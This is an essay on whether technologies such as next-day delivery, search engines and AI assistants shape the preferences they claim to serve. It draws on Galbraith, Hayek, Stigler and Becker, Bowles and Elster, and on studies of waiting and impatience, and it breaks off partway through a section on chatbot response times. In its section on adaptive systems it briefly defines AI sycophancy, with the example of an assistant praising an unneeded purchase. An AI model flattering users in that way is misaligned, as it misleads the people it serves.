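# Whether technologies shape the preferences they serve, and how to tell

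## What does it mean to say that a technology shaped a preference?

A person who has had next-day delivery for two years orders a desk lamp and says they need it tomorrow. Before they signed up, they might have waited most of a week for the same lamp without minding. The retailer can cite the customer's statement as proof that fast delivery meets a need, and a critic can answer that fast delivery created the need.

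Companies defend air conditioning, social media feeds and AI assistants in the same way, by saying that people want them. Economists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied how far these wants come from the products themselves. But they don't all mean the same thing by "preference", and much of the disagreement depends on which meaning they use.

### Stated, revealed and shaped preferences

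A preference is a comparison, as when the customer ranks getting a lamp tomorrow above getting it on Friday. A *stated preference* is what a person says they want when asked in a survey, an interview or a rating, such as "I need it tomorrow." A *revealed preference* is what an observer infers that a person wants from their choices or actions, such as clicking the next-day button. Under the simplest rule in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, one option counts as at least as good as another if the person picks it from a set containing both.

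What people say they prefer and what they choose are both imperfect evidence of their preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) points out that people may not answer honestly and that the wording of a question can sway them. People can also choose out of tradition, habit or moral commitment, and an observer who sees only the click can't tell why they made it.

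A *shaped preference* is a stated or revealed preference that would have been different had the person not lived with the technology. "Shaped" describes where the preference came from, while "stated" and "revealed" describe how other people found out about it, so a preference can be both shaped and stated. If two years of fast parcels have made a three-day wait feel intolerable, "I need it tomorrow" is a sincere report of a shaped want, and more careful survey wording won't remove the shaping. Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (reissued 2016) takes up the fable of the fox who, because he can't reach the grapes, comes to believe they are sour.

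An observer of choices can also make the opposite mistake and miss a change in preference. Suppose the retailer offers three dollars off for waiting until Friday and the customer accepts. The order history makes the customer look patient. But the customer may once have been willing to wait until Friday without a discount. If so, the customer has become less patient, and the order history doesn't show it because the discount made up for the difference.

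Surveys about delivery need to be read with this in mind. For *Great Expectations* (2026), the consultancy AlixPartners asked 1,000 US consumers for the longest wait they would accept for free shipping. The figure was 5.5 days in 2012, stayed near 3.5 for several years, and fell to 2.6 in 2026. Yet many people would apparently give up some speed to save money. Nearly nine in ten respondents said they would at least sometimes choose slower delivery for a meaningful discount or reward. In the survey behind McKinsey's *What do US consumers want from e-commerce deliveries?*, 90 percent were willing to wait two or three days, especially if it saved them the shipping cost.

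### Compared with what?

The definition of a shaped preference contains a comparison with something that did not happen. Let W be the longest wait the customer will accept for the lamp. Then

shaping effect = W (with two years of next-day delivery) − W (without it),

where both quantities belong to the same person at the same moment. If the customer now accepts one day and would otherwise have accepted four, the effect is minus three days. The four days are the *counterfactual baseline*: the preference the person would have had without the technology, against which one measures shaping.

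Nobody observes that baseline. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) sets out the general problem. It defines the effect of a treatment t on a unit u, relative to an alternative c, as Yₜ(u) − Y_c(u), the outcome under t minus the outcome under c. No one can observe both outcomes for the same unit, so no one can observe the effect. The lamp customer had fast parcels throughout those two years, so no one can observe what the same customer would have preferred without them.

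Researchers can still estimate an average effect over many people, using any of several study designs. But an average may not tell us much about this customer. A mean shift of one day could come from every customer moving by one day, or from a quarter of them moving by four days while the rest did not move.

The customer's earlier self is an unreliable baseline, because their preferences could have changed without the delivery service. They accepted a five-day wait before they signed up and accept only one day now, but they may also have had a baby in the meantime, or taken a job with long hours, and become less patient anyway. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) considers two baselines for recommender systems, the software that picks which items to show each user. It calls the first, a user's initial preferences,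 very crude because people routinely change what they want. The second is the set of preferences the user would develop under a recommender that picked items at random. The paper treats this as an approximation to having no recommender, but it can only be a rough one, since the user is still being shown a feed.

For delivery, it also matters a lot what "without next-day delivery" means. It could mean that this one customer never signed up while everybody else did, in which case the lighting shop down the road has still closed and colleagues still expect things overnight. It could also mean that nobody had the service, in which case the shop may well be open. These baselines can give very different answers about the same person. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes a similar point about AI systems. It argues that minimal intervention may be a sensible baseline in some settings,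 while the fairer comparison for an educational system might be a human tutor, and it treats the choice as partly a moral one. Anyone who claims that a technology shaped a preference should at least say which alternative they have in mind.

### Six changes that look like "now they want it"

Suppose everyone agrees on the baseline, and the customer really does want next-day delivery more than they otherwise would. At least six different things could have happened. An order history would look much the same in every case, but the cases come apart if one imagines the retailer ending the service. (The forecasts that follow come from what the terms mean, not from trials in which retailers took next-day delivery away.)

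The least troubling possibility is *learning*, a change in what a person believes about a product, with their underlying tastes unchanged. The customer used to assume that next-day parcels arrived late or crushed, and then found that they don't. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave this kind of change an exact form. Let U(X) be how desirable a person finds X, and let A be something they come to believe. Then, in the version the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the new desirability of X equals the old desirability of X and A together:

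U_A(X) = U(A ∩ X).

Our customer always valued reliable next-day delivery and has now learned that this service is reliable. If the retailer withdrew it, the customer would be sorry and would sign up with any rival they trusted equally. If there were no such rival, they would wait for lamps as calmly as they used to.

*Habit formation* means that using something now raises later demand for it. For example, a customer of a fast-delivery app no longer keeps spare bulbs in the cupboard, because they can order more at eleven at night. If the app were withdrawn, they would have some bad weeks of reaching for it and running out of things. After that, they would presumably go back to planning ahead, and their demand for the app would fade because they were no longer using it.

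Habit is easily confused with a moved *reference point*, the level of speed, comfort or attention a person treats as normal, so that less feels like a loss. Two-day delivery would delight a household used to waiting a week but annoy the lamp customer, who is used to one day, even if that customer rarely orders anything. If the service ended, the lamp customer would complain loudly at first. Whether the complaints died down would depend on whether, and how quickly, their sense of normal drifted back.

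AlixPartners read the drop to 2.6 days as "a reset in perceived feasibility" as well as rising impatience. That phrase could mean that people have learned retailers can deliver in under three days, or that anything slower now feels like a delay. We can't tell which by asking people the longest wait they would accept. A sudden fall after years of stability looks more like a change in beliefs or expectations than a change in taste, though results from a single consultancy's survey of a thousand people can also jump for other reasons, such as sampling error.

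Sometimes nothing about the customer has changed. The lighting shop closed after its customers moved online, and next-day delivery is now the only way to get a lamp by tomorrow. Before the service existed, this customer would also have wanted a lamp by tomorrow, and would have walked down the road and bought one. Withdrawing the service now would leave them worse off than they were before it existed. Getting used to its absence would not restore what they had lost, and somebody would have to open a shop. The customer's view of the shop may also change later. Elster observes that people tend to adjust their aspirations to their possibilities, and calls the result adaptive preferences. In time the customer may come to say that the shop was overpriced and never had anything nice. By then, losing the shop has changed how they evaluate it, so their saying that they don't miss it is poor evidence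 that they lost nothing when it closed.

Other people's expectations can also sustain the demand, through a social norm. Suppose the lamp is for a school play, and the teacher asks for it on Monday and expects it on Wednesday because every parent can get anything in a day. Franklin and colleagues separate descriptive norms, which concern how most people behave, from injunctive norms, which concern what most people prefer and value. Fast ordering could well begin as something parents happen to do and become something they are expected to do, so that a parent who brings the lamp on Friday has let the class down. If the retailer cut off only this parent, they would still need the lamp on Wednesday just as much, and would have to face the teacher without it. If every parent lost the service, the teacher would probably learn to ask a week ahead, and parents would no longer need the lamp so quickly.

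The sixth possibility is a changed taste. The customer's beliefs, routines, sense of what is normal, shops and neighbours are all the same, but they have come to like speed for its own sake. If the service ended, they would still prefer quick service to slow, would pay another firm for it, and might still miss it years later. A changed taste is the hardest of the six to establish, because an observer can establish it only by ruling out the other five.

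Some economists have doubted that the concept of preference change is needed. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in information, prices and income, could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two reasons to doubt this. Formal models that explain preference change by changes in belief work only under fairly strong constraints, and most people can remember their own tastes changing. For example, an adult who no longer enjoys a childhood game usually hasn't learned a new fact about it.

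Any of the six can make a preference count as shaped, provided that the change would not have happened without the technology. The closed shop and the impatient teacher probably meet that condition only if the baseline is a world in which nobody had next-day delivery. A shaped preference also need not be false, since the customer who learned that the courier is reliable now has a better-informed preference. Whether a want deserves less weight because a product created it is a separate and much older dispute.

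Ending the service would not recover the baseline either. Losing something has the same result as never having had it only if the effect of the earlier exposure passes and does not alter later measurements, an assumption Holland calls causal transience. The assumption usually holds for light switches. But six months after the last next-day parcel, a customer still knows how quick a courier can be and still has no lighting shop.

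### Preferences about preferences

The lamp customer may want the lamp tomorrow and also wish they didn't mind waiting. That wish is a *second-order preference*, a preference about one's own preferences. The usual philosophical example is an addict who would prefer not to prefer smoking. Franklin and colleagues add that people also care how their preferences come about. The customer might accept an impatience that grew out of a busy year but resent the same impatience if a countdown timer at the checkout had produced it. In a story by the philosopher Elijah Millgram, a car salesman makes himself want the useless accessories he has to sell. After he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all of them fitted, and he decides not to act on the want because he remembers how he got it. Second-order preferences don't settle every conflict, though, because a faint wish to be more patient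 shouldn't automatically override a strong desire for the lamp, and a technology can presumably shape the wish too.

### Systems that adjust to the user

Unlike a delivery van, which works in much the same way for every customer, feeds, online shops and AI assistants can adjust to the individual. Describing them requires some further terms. *Engagement optimisation* is training or tuning a system to increase clicks, time spent or return visits. Carroll and colleagues note that a system could score well on these measures even if it had completely overwritten its users' preferences, as long as they stayed engaged. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user more than is warranted, as when a shopping assistant praises a customer's decision to buy a desk lamp they don't need. *Personalisation* is adjusting a system's output to a particular user based on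 their past behaviour, stored memories or profile. For example, an online shop might tick the next-day delivery box in advance for a customer who nearly always chooses it. *Lock-in* is a state in which a system keeps serving a person's earlier preferences and so makes them harder to revise, as when that customer has decided to accept slower delivery but still finds the next-day box ticked at every checkout.

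## Is a want less worth satisfying if the product created it?

Suppose fast parcels did make the lamp customer impatient. The retailer can still point out that the impatience is real and that next-day delivery relieves it. But in *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that a product earns little credit for satisfying a want it created. He called this dependence of wants on production the "dependence effect".

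### Galbraith's argument

Galbraith was attacking the way economists justified ever-growing output. Economists agree that the more bread a person has, the less another loaf matters to them, so one might expect output in general to matter less as a society gets richer. By Galbraith's account, his colleagues avoided this conclusion by refusing to compare one person's satisfactions at different times. Someone who bought bread when poor and buys a car when rich has changed in the meantime, and nobody can prove that the car matters less to them than the bread did. Galbraith found this hard to believe but admitted he couldn't disprove it, so he argued along a different line:

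1. Producing more goods is important because people urgently want the goods.
2. A want can support that claim only if it would exist without the production that satisfies it.
3. In a rich society, production creates a substantial part of the wants it satisfies. It does so passively, when one household's new car makes the neighbours want one, and actively, through advertising and salesmanship.
4. So for that part of production, the fact that people want the goods is not good evidence that producing them makes anyone better off.

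Galbraith defended the second premise with a story about a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts, kitchenware, or orange squash. If he did not raise the demons, it is kind to find him the goods he craves. But if he raised them himself, and each attempt to calm them stirs them up further, he might wonder whether he needs more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith accepted that a society can be right to satisfy wants with bizarre or even immoral origins. He objected only when the process of satisfying the wants also creates them.

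Some arithmetic helps here. Suppose the lamp customer pays eight dollars for next-day delivery, and let V stand for how well off they are, leaving the fee aside. The payment shows that

V(impatient, lamp tomorrow) − V(impatient, lamp on Friday)

is worth at least eight dollars to them. To know whether the delivery service has improved their life, though, we would need

V(impatient, lamp tomorrow) − V(patient, lamp on Friday),

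and the payment tells us nothing about that. If the customer would once have been just as content with a lamp on Friday, they are now eight dollars poorer and no better off.

Galbraith's careful conclusion was that we can't assume welfare is greater at a higher level of production, because it may be the same. But he also wrote, less carefully, that the usefulness of goods whose demand depends on contrivance is zero once we leave the contrivance out. His premises don't support this much stronger claim, because a lack of good evidence that a thing is valuable isn't evidence that it is worthless.

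### Hayek and the taste for novels

In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek granted that innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest by seeing others enjoy things. But he argued that if learning a want from others made it unimportant, all of human culture would be unimportant. Nobody felt a need for literature before there was any, and Hayek's own taste for Jane Austen did not originate with him. Schools deliberately teach children to like poetry, and we don't think that makes poetry worthless.

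This defeats the claim that created wants count for nothing, and also the second premise if it means that learned wants can never justify anything. Galbraith's careful conclusion survives. A reader of Austen is presumably better off for having acquired the taste, because it gave them a pleasure they would otherwise have lacked. The impatient customer may have gained nothing similar. Books created one want and parcels the other, so to tell the two cases apart we have to ask what reading adds to a life. Galbraith's careful conclusion requires only that we can't tell them apart just by observing that readers now want novels.

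Hayek's argument about policy was stronger. He recalled Europeans who went short of food to dress respectably. Their spending may have been misguided, but it did not show that they had more income than they knew how to use. Similarly, a society can waste money on contrived wants and still have serious unmet private needs.

Hayek also accused Galbraith of blurring the difference between influencing a want and determining it. Every producer tries to make consumers like its products, but each consumer also sees rival offers and the example of friends and neighbours, so no producer can decide what a particular consumer will want. Hayek conceded that if producers could deliberately decide this, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

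Some evidence supports Hayek. *Tackling Keynes' question* (Chai 2017) reviews long-run studies of consumption, including one of American spending on shoes. Between 1955 and 1970 the average consumer bought about three pairs a year. Demand hardly grew, even though incomes were rising, prices were falling and shoe companies presumably wanted to sell more. Spending took off later, as people began to use shoes to signal status and to buy specialised kinds such as athletic shoes. *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles 1998) cites research in which personal contact did considerably more than advertising to make people switch brands of food, soap and other consumer goods.

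These findings count against the idea that advertisers are all-powerful, but they do little to weaken the rest of Galbraith's case. He had included imitation of neighbours as a source of wants from the start, and a want can depend on production without any one firm having planned it. Competition doesn't remove the problem either, because rivals can all encourage the same want. If every large retailer competes on speed, customers can choose between retailers but are unlikely to see advertisements that promote waiting.

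Hayek's distinction matters more when we ask who is responsible for a want. A seller who only influences a customer is one influence among many, while a seller who produces the want could have produced a different one. Hayek thought no seller could produce wants in this sense. A feed that selects much of what a person sees is at least more likely to do so than a detergent manufacturer was in 1961, but only experiments can show how much it can shape what that person wants.

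### Learning to enjoy music without a change of taste

Galbraith and Hayek agreed that people's wants change and disagreed about what follows. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, tried to do without changes of taste altogether. In their model, people don't value market goods for their own sake. Households use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately care about. One of these is "music appreciation", M:

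M = M(t, S),

where t is time spent on music and S is the skill that makes listening rewarding. Past listening increases S, which Stigler and Becker call "consumption capital". The listener's ranking of music against everything else stays the same throughout.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner gets one unit of appreciation from an hour of Bach, and gets four units from an hour after a year of listening. If the listener values an hour at $12, the cost of a unit has fallen from $12 to $3, and people usually consume more of a thing when it gets cheaper. Suppose also that the beginner listened for 10 hours a week and so got 10 units. If the experienced listener wants 60 units a week, they will spend 15 hours on music and look like someone who has developed a passion. If they want only 20, they will spend five hours.

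In the same model, using heroin reduces a person's capacity for later euphoria, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin to produce. If the user is unwilling to give up much euphoria, heroin use rises while euphoria declines, even though the user's tastes haven't changed. A customer who has stopped keeping spare bulbs because an app delivers them could be in a very mild version of this position, if each order leaves them slightly worse at planning ahead. Stigler and Becker add that a heroin user who accurately foresaw these effects would still be worse off if somebody prevented the use, but this defence doesn't cover people who didn't foresee them.

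Stigler and Becker treat advertising as a supplier of knowledge, "whether real or fancied". An advertisement leads buyers to believe that they get more of what they care about from each unit of the product. This undermines one of Galbraith's supporting arguments, that wants can't be urgent if they respond to advertising, because nobody has to tell a hungry man that he needs food. Stigler and Becker observe that people won't eat berries to prevent scurvy unless they know that the berries contain vitamin C. A sailor with scurvy has an urgent need and may well have to hear about the remedy from someone selling it.

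The same ambiguity affects consumer technology. The Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* treats the iPhone and iPad as products that created their own demand. It cites Jobs's 1998 remark that people often don't know what they want until someone shows it to them. But people who are shown a product might acquire a new taste, or they might learn that the product suits tastes they already had, which is the explanation Stigler and Becker would always give.

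The word "always" is the problem. An article in Mises Daily complained that the two economists had defined changes of taste out of existence, since whatever anyone would ordinarily call a change of taste becomes a change in consumption capital. Stigler and Becker acknowledged that their thesis could not be proved directly and asked readers to judge it by how much behaviour it helped to explain. It does yield some predictions. For instance, a price rise should cut the use of harmfully addictive goods only a little and the use of beneficially addictive ones a lot.

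### What would show that preferences themselves had changed?

Bowles took the opposite view, that markets and other institutions change preferences as well as prices and knowledge. He used "preferences" broadly, for any lasting attribute of a person that helps explain their actions, including values, habits and commitments. People mostly pick these up the way they pick up an accent, he thought, without choosing to. He described five routes:

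- Markets affect how people see a choice. Buying a service feels different from receiving it as a citizen.
- Rewards can alter people's own motives for doing something.
- Institutions affect which norms survive, for example by making a good reputation more or less worth having.
- The tasks people do all day shape their values as well as their abilities.
- Economic life changes who brings children up and whom they copy.

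Bowles also proposed a way to distinguish a changed preference from a mere response to circumstances. If an institution has changed what people want, the change should help explain their behaviour in places where the institution is absent. He cited a 1965 experiment in which Paul Breer and Edwin Locke gave people different sets of tasks for less than four hours. Afterwards the participants' attitudes had shifted, both on how to organise a work group and on abstract questions about the individual and society. Bowles also cited research on farming and herding peoples. Farmers in mainly herding tribes valued independence almost twice as highly as farmers in mainly farming tribes, so their own work can't fully explain their values.

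Neither finding refutes Stigler and Becker's view. The experiment's participants might have learned something about how groups work, which would be a change of belief, and the tribes presumably differed in many ways besides their livelihoods. Bowles himself wrote that little of the evidence would convince a confirmed sceptic, and that nobody knew how long such traits last after the environment that produced them is gone.

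Later experiments have strengthened his case somewhat. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2011), in *Economic incentives and social preferences*, surveyed 50 experimental studies of how people respond to explicit incentives to act in the public interest. The incentives sometimes worked less well than expected for purely selfish people, and sometimes backfired, which suggests that a payment does more than make an action more attractive. But people can also infer something from a payment, such as that others aren't contributing without one, and a response that lasts only as long as the payment isn't yet a new preference.

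A better test would measure the supposed capital separately. Researchers could take people with a year's exposure to some kind of music and compare them with people who had less exposure but scored equally well on a test of musical skill. Both groups would get the same information and face the same prices. If the exposed group still chose more of the music, skill and knowledge would be poor explanations. Chai's review describes a mechanism that could produce this result. Someone who always sleeps on one kind of bed sheet may come to like those sheets through simple association, however tired or rested they are. A defender of fixed tastes could always propose some further kind of capital that nobody had measured, so the test works only if both sides agree beforehand on what counts as capital. (Separating habit from other causes of repeated use raises problems of its own, which a later section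 takes up.)

The answer affects the calculation about the lamp. If tastes are fixed, we can measure the patient customer and the impatient one on a single scale and ask, at least in principle, which is better off. If Bowles is right, the two are on different scales. He concluded that economists can't coherently evaluate a policy while ignoring its effect on preferences. He also thought that the public has an interest in how people come by their wants, because a person's generosity benefits others and a person's taste for smoking harms them. But he acknowledged that economists who built on this would have to face the long-standing liberal reluctance to rank some people's ends above others'.

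### Wants that shrink and wants that grow

In *Sour grapes*, Elster asks why a society should be judged by how well it satisfies wants if the wants come from a process that has already settled the choice. The fox in the fable has decided the grapes are sour, but the fact that he doesn't want them doesn't justify someone else eating them. In a preface to the book, the philosopher Richard Holton argues that if people's desires adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying desires would give no guidance.

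Now suppose somebody brings the fox grapes every morning. After a few months, a morning without them may feel like a hardship. In both stories, what is available explains what the fox wants, so we can't tell much about how well he is doing from whether he gets what he wants. We may overlook what he is missing when he can't reach the grapes, because he looks content, and once he gets them every day, we may credit them with a contentment he had before they came.

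Growing wants aren't always a bad sign, though. Elster discusses a study of American soldiers that found more frustration about promotion in the branches where promotion was more likely. The usual explanation is that good prospects raised excessive hopes. Elster suggests that soldiers with poor prospects may instead have stopped wanting promotion, and that better prospects released them from that resignation. The same could be true of a housebound person who gave up caring about fresh food and starts to care again once a shop delivers it. The delivery service shaped that want, but the person's earlier indifference came from resignation, and it would be odd to call it the more authentic preference.

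Elster also considers people who come to prefer whichever place they have lived in, the city or the countryside. Their preferences can't settle where they should live, since each place produces a preference for itself. One could instead compare how satisfied they would be living in the city with city tastes and living in the country with country tastes. The lamp customer's eight dollars did not provide this comparison, and according to Galbraith, economists had ruled out comparisons of this kind.

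### Testing a want by its history

If creation alone doesn't discredit a want, perhaps a particular kind of history does. One suggestion is to discount wants that somebody instilled on purpose, but that would rule out the wants literature teachers instil and could leave in envy of the neighbour's car, which can arise without anyone intending it.

Elster put more weight on awareness. The fox's preferences change without his noticing, but a person who knows that some options are out of reach can deliberately cultivate a liking for the others. Elster called this character planning and thought it compatible with autonomy. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, replied that a rule against unconsciously formed preferences would exclude far too many. People rarely decide to become hungry or sleepy, but their wish for dinner or sleep is still their own.

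Elster thought reversibility could help too. What someone learns by living in the city stays with them when they leave, while a preference that came from getting used to the city may fade. He recognised that this isn't a reliable guide, because an addiction can also outlast the circumstances that produced it.

Many philosophers have looked to second-order preferences instead. Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in the light of higher-order values. On this view, we might discount a want that the person would reject on reflection. Colburn recounts Marilyn Friedman's counterexample of a woman brought up to believe that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient wants. On Dworkin's view we would discount her reluctance, yet it seems much more her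 own than her wish to obey. Whatever shaped a person's wants may also have shaped the higher-order values she uses to judge them.

Colburn himself proposes looking for covert influence, where the person has to be unaware of what explains their preference. The fox fits, because he could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew he thought so only because they were out of reach. A checkout timer that restarts for every visitor would probably fit too, because shoppers feel the urgency only if they don't know how the timer works. This test is narrower than a ban on unconscious influence, and it doesn't condemn hunger. But it misses some wants that people would gladly be rid of, such as the craving of a smoker who knows exactly how it arose.

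One test that combines these ideas is whether the person would still endorse the want after learning how it arose. This handles the timer and the smoker, but it can reject harmless pleasures. Someone who learns that they love a song because of a car advertisement may disown it out of pride and lose something they enjoyed. Friedman's problem also remains, since the obedient wife might hear the full story of her upbringing and approve of it.

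Even a test that got all these cases right would only test autonomy, or whether the want is really the person's own, but Galbraith was asking whether the person is better off. The lamp customer could learn that two years of fast parcels had made them impatient, decide they didn't mind, and keep paying eight dollars each time to be as content as they used to be without paying.

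## Do faster services make people less willing to wait?

A retailer that cuts its delivery time from five days to one may please its customers for a while. But they may come to expect one-day delivery, so that the five-day wait they used to accept starts to feel slow.

A formula makes this claim easier to test. Let w be how long a person waits and R the wait they treat as normal. Suppose that

annoyance = c·w + k·max(0, w − R).

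The first term is the basic burden of waiting, c for each day. The second adds k for each day beyond R, the wait a person considers normal, and is zero if the parcel arrives by then. Someone with R = 5 who waits three days bears only the basic burden, while someone with R = 1 bears an extra 2k for the same wait. If R drifts towards a person's recent waits, then after a speed-up the old speed should bother people more than it used to, and after a slowdown the longer wait should bother them less and less as they get used to it.

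### When Google slowed its search engine

Google has run something close to a test of the second prediction, though for a different purpose. *Speed Matters* (Brutlag, 2009) describes experiments in which the company delayed search results for some users but not others. Delays of 100 to 400 milliseconds cut daily searches per user by 0.2 to 0.6 percent, averaged over four or six weeks.

The drop in searches grew over time. Users with a 400-millisecond delay made 0.44 percent fewer searches than the comparison group in the first three weeks and 0.76 percent fewer in the next three. (Brutlag's longer 2009 write-up, *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, gives the second figure as 0.74.) In the five weeks after Google removed the delay, the same users still made 0.21 percent fewer searches.

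The formula predicts the opposite. If users' sense of normal speed had shifted towards the slower one, the loss should have shrunk over the six weeks. When the delay ended, the ordinary speed should have felt quick, and if anything these users should have searched more than the comparison group. Instead they seem to have got used to searching less, which looks like habit formation in reverse. Or they may have learned that Google was slow and taken some of their questions elsewhere. Their sense of normal speed could still have shifted if one of these effects was large enough to hide it.

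So the speed people had last month affects how much they use a service this month. But the experiments can't show that fast service makes people impatient, because nobody got a faster service than the one they started with.

The users may not even have noticed. Arapakis, Bai and Cambazoglu (2014), in *A Controlled User Study on Human Perception of Web Search Latency*, had 12 people type searches into Google and into Yahoo, which was generally slower. A script added up to 1.75 seconds to the response, and after each search the participants said whether it had felt slow or normal. They could not reliably detect an added delay of less than half a second on either site. When the script added 0.75 seconds, they noticed it about 82 percent of the time on Google but did no better than chance on Yahoo.

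This fits the idea that people judge a wait against what they are used to. But the participants had practised on each site just before the test, so their standard may have been only a few minutes old. Yahoo's response times also varied more, which would make an added delay harder to notice whatever a person was used to. And noticing a delay is different from minding it. In a second study, Arapakis and colleagues had 20 people do ten-minute search tasks, half of them on each site. The average frustration rating on Google, on a seven-point scale, was 2.8 with no added delay and 2.6 with 1.75 seconds added.

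### Do people with fast connections give up sooner?

A much larger study, *Video Stream Quality Impacts Viewer Behavior* (Krishnan and Sitaraman, 2013), seems to bear more directly on the claim. It covered 23 million attempts by 6.7 million people to watch an online video. Hardly anyone gave up in the first two seconds. After that, the abandonment rate rose by 5.8 percent with each further second of waiting. People with better connections gave up sooner, and people on mobile connections were the most patient.

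People on different connections may watch different videos and live in different countries, so the researchers matched viewers on both. They randomly paired a fibre viewer who had abandoned a video before it started with a mobile viewer who had abandoned the same video in the same country, then checked who had given up sooner. The fibre viewer gave up sooner more often, by a margin of 38.25 percent of all pairs. Fibre viewers also tended to give up sooner than viewers on cable or DSL (broadband over a telephone line), but by smaller margins, and the comparison between cable and DSL was inconclusive.

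Matching can remove only the differences that researchers have measured. Krishnan and Sitaraman didn't know the viewers' ages, and they warn that their method can't give definitive proof of cause. Nobody assigned these connections at random, so impatient people may be more likely to pay for fibre. Someone watching on a phone at a bus stop may also wait longer because they have little else to do. Viewers' expectations about delays could matter too. A five-second stall on fibre may well mean that something has broken, while a stall that long on a mobile connection usually ends. A viewer who knows this has good reason to leave sooner on fibre, even if they dislike waiting no more than anyone else.

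Comparing only abandoned videos can also make fibre viewers look less patient than mobile viewers when they aren't. Suppose the two groups are equally patient, and in each of them some people give up after three seconds and the rest after eight. If videos take ten seconds to start on mobile connections, everyone gives up. If they nearly always start within five seconds on fibre, the people willing to wait eight seconds get to watch, and almost all the abandoned videos come from those who give up after three. The paper's graphs of abandonment at each length of delay have a similar weakness, because they leave out viewers whose video had already started by then.

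Krishnan and Sitaraman also cite a 2006 survey of 1,058 online shoppers, the source of a "4-second rule" for how long people will wait for a web page, and take later findings about 400-millisecond delays as a sign that users have become less patient. But comparing the two doesn't reveal a trend, because the shoppers were describing when they would leave a website, while Google's users were searching a fraction of a percent less. AlixPartners repeated the same question over many years, but its survey can't show whether faster delivery caused the drop.

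### What callers have learned to expect

When people used to fast services hang up or click away, it can be hard to tell whether they dislike waiting more or have different beliefs about how long the wait will be. For example, a viewer may leave a stalled video because they think it is broken.

Researchers have studied this in call centres, where callers can't see the queue. *Adaptive behavior of impatient customers in tele-queues* (2002) assumes that callers adjust their patience to the wait they expect, and offers evidence that they do. Planners had sometimes assumed that patience stays the same however much the service improves. According to Chicago Booth's *Hang Up or Hold On?*, a model that drops this assumption, based on 1.3 million calls to an Israeli bank, predicts more realistically how long callers will hold.

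*Impact of Callers' History on Abandonment* finds that callers who waited less in the past are more likely to hang up in future. Quick answers may have made these callers less patient. But some people hang up early on every call, which also gives them a history of short waits. The paper notes that the pattern can't separate how much callers dislike waiting from how long they expect to wait. It therefore fits a model in which callers update their beliefs about how long they will wait after each call. Such a model can separate the two only if callers learn in roughly the way it assumes.

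*The Reference Effect of Delay Announcements*, which draws on two call centres of an Israeli bank, identifies two further obstacles. Researchers can't observe the reference points that customers use, and waiting may get harder to bear as it goes on. A caller who feels this way will put up with a few minutes and then suddenly lose patience. It would look as if the wait had exceeded what the caller considered normal, even if the caller had no such standard in mind.

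### Faster parcels

Better evidence comes from retailers that changed their delivery speed in only some places. The American Marketing Association's *Is Faster Delivery Worth It for Your Firm’s Bottom Line?* summarises a 2019 study by Marshall Fisher, Santiago Gallino and Joseph Xu of a US clothing retailer. The retailer had sent all its online orders from one warehouse in the east. When it opened a second warehouse in the west, western customers began to get their parcels sooner, without any announcement. The researchers compared the change in sales in the west with the change elsewhere to cancel out anything affecting the whole country.

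Delivery had taken about seven business days. For each day the retailer saved, online sales rose by 1.45 percent on average, and sales in its physical shops rose too. The effect grew gradually as customers placed more orders. The researchers name customer learning as one of the two main drivers, though one would expect roughly the same pattern if speed creates a demand for speed. Learning fits the details. Nobody had told customers about the change, so they could find out only by ordering. People with less experience of the online shop responded more in the short run, and experienced customers responded more in the long run, perhaps because they had firmer beliefs about how slow the retailer was.

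Higher sales don't show that customers became less patient. Western customers may have bought more because they liked getting a jacket in four days, but still have been willing to wait seven if the new warehouse had closed. To learn whether they had become less willing to wait, the researchers would have needed to observe how they responded to slow delivery again.

In *The Value of Last-Mile Delivery in Online Retail*, Lu, Cui and colleagues followed about 100,000 customers of Cainiao, a Chinese logistics company that had asked people to collect parcels from local stations. Between 2020 and 2022 it introduced home delivery, at different dates for different customers. Among those who got the service in August 2021, orders jumped at once and then stayed at about the new level. Home delivery was more convenient but not necessarily faster. Still, if using a convenience steadily increased the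 appetite for it, one would expect orders to keep rising. The steady level doesn't rule out a change in the customers' reference point, though, since they might have been furious if they'd had to go back to the station.

Comparing customers who happen to get fast delivery with customers who don't is much less reliable. *The Impact of Market Growth on Delivery Speed* found that newer customers of the Chinese retailer JD.com get slower deliveries than long-standing ones, partly because of where they live. If the long-standing customers were less patient, it would be hard to tell whether faster delivery, loyalty or living in a well-served city was the reason.

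People may also want speed only up to a point. In research from Columbia Business School, promising delivery one day sooner raised demand by 1.98 percent on average, about as much as a 3.14 percent discount. But customers mainly wanted retailers to speed up their slowest items. If that's right, each day saved matters less to customers than the one before, which should limit how far impatience can grow.

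Amazon's deliveries slowed briefly in 2020. *Optimizing the delivery speed promise can boost sales* (2020) recounts that the company quoted waits of a month for some orders, and that shoppers went to competitors such as Walmart that promised to deliver much sooner. This is weak evidence that Amazon had made its customers impatient, because a month is far longer than most people waited for parcels before next-day delivery existed, and even a perfectly patient customer would choose the shop that delivers first.

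### Waiting for a chatbot

AI assistants are a newer case, and their response times vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the user. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used this variation in data from two sources. The first was compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The second was WildChat, a collection of millions of ChatGPT conversations recorded with users' consent. The researchers measured how slow each reply was, given its length and the model that wrote it. To isolate the effect of waiting, they also looked at slowdowns caused by heavy demand on the company running the model.

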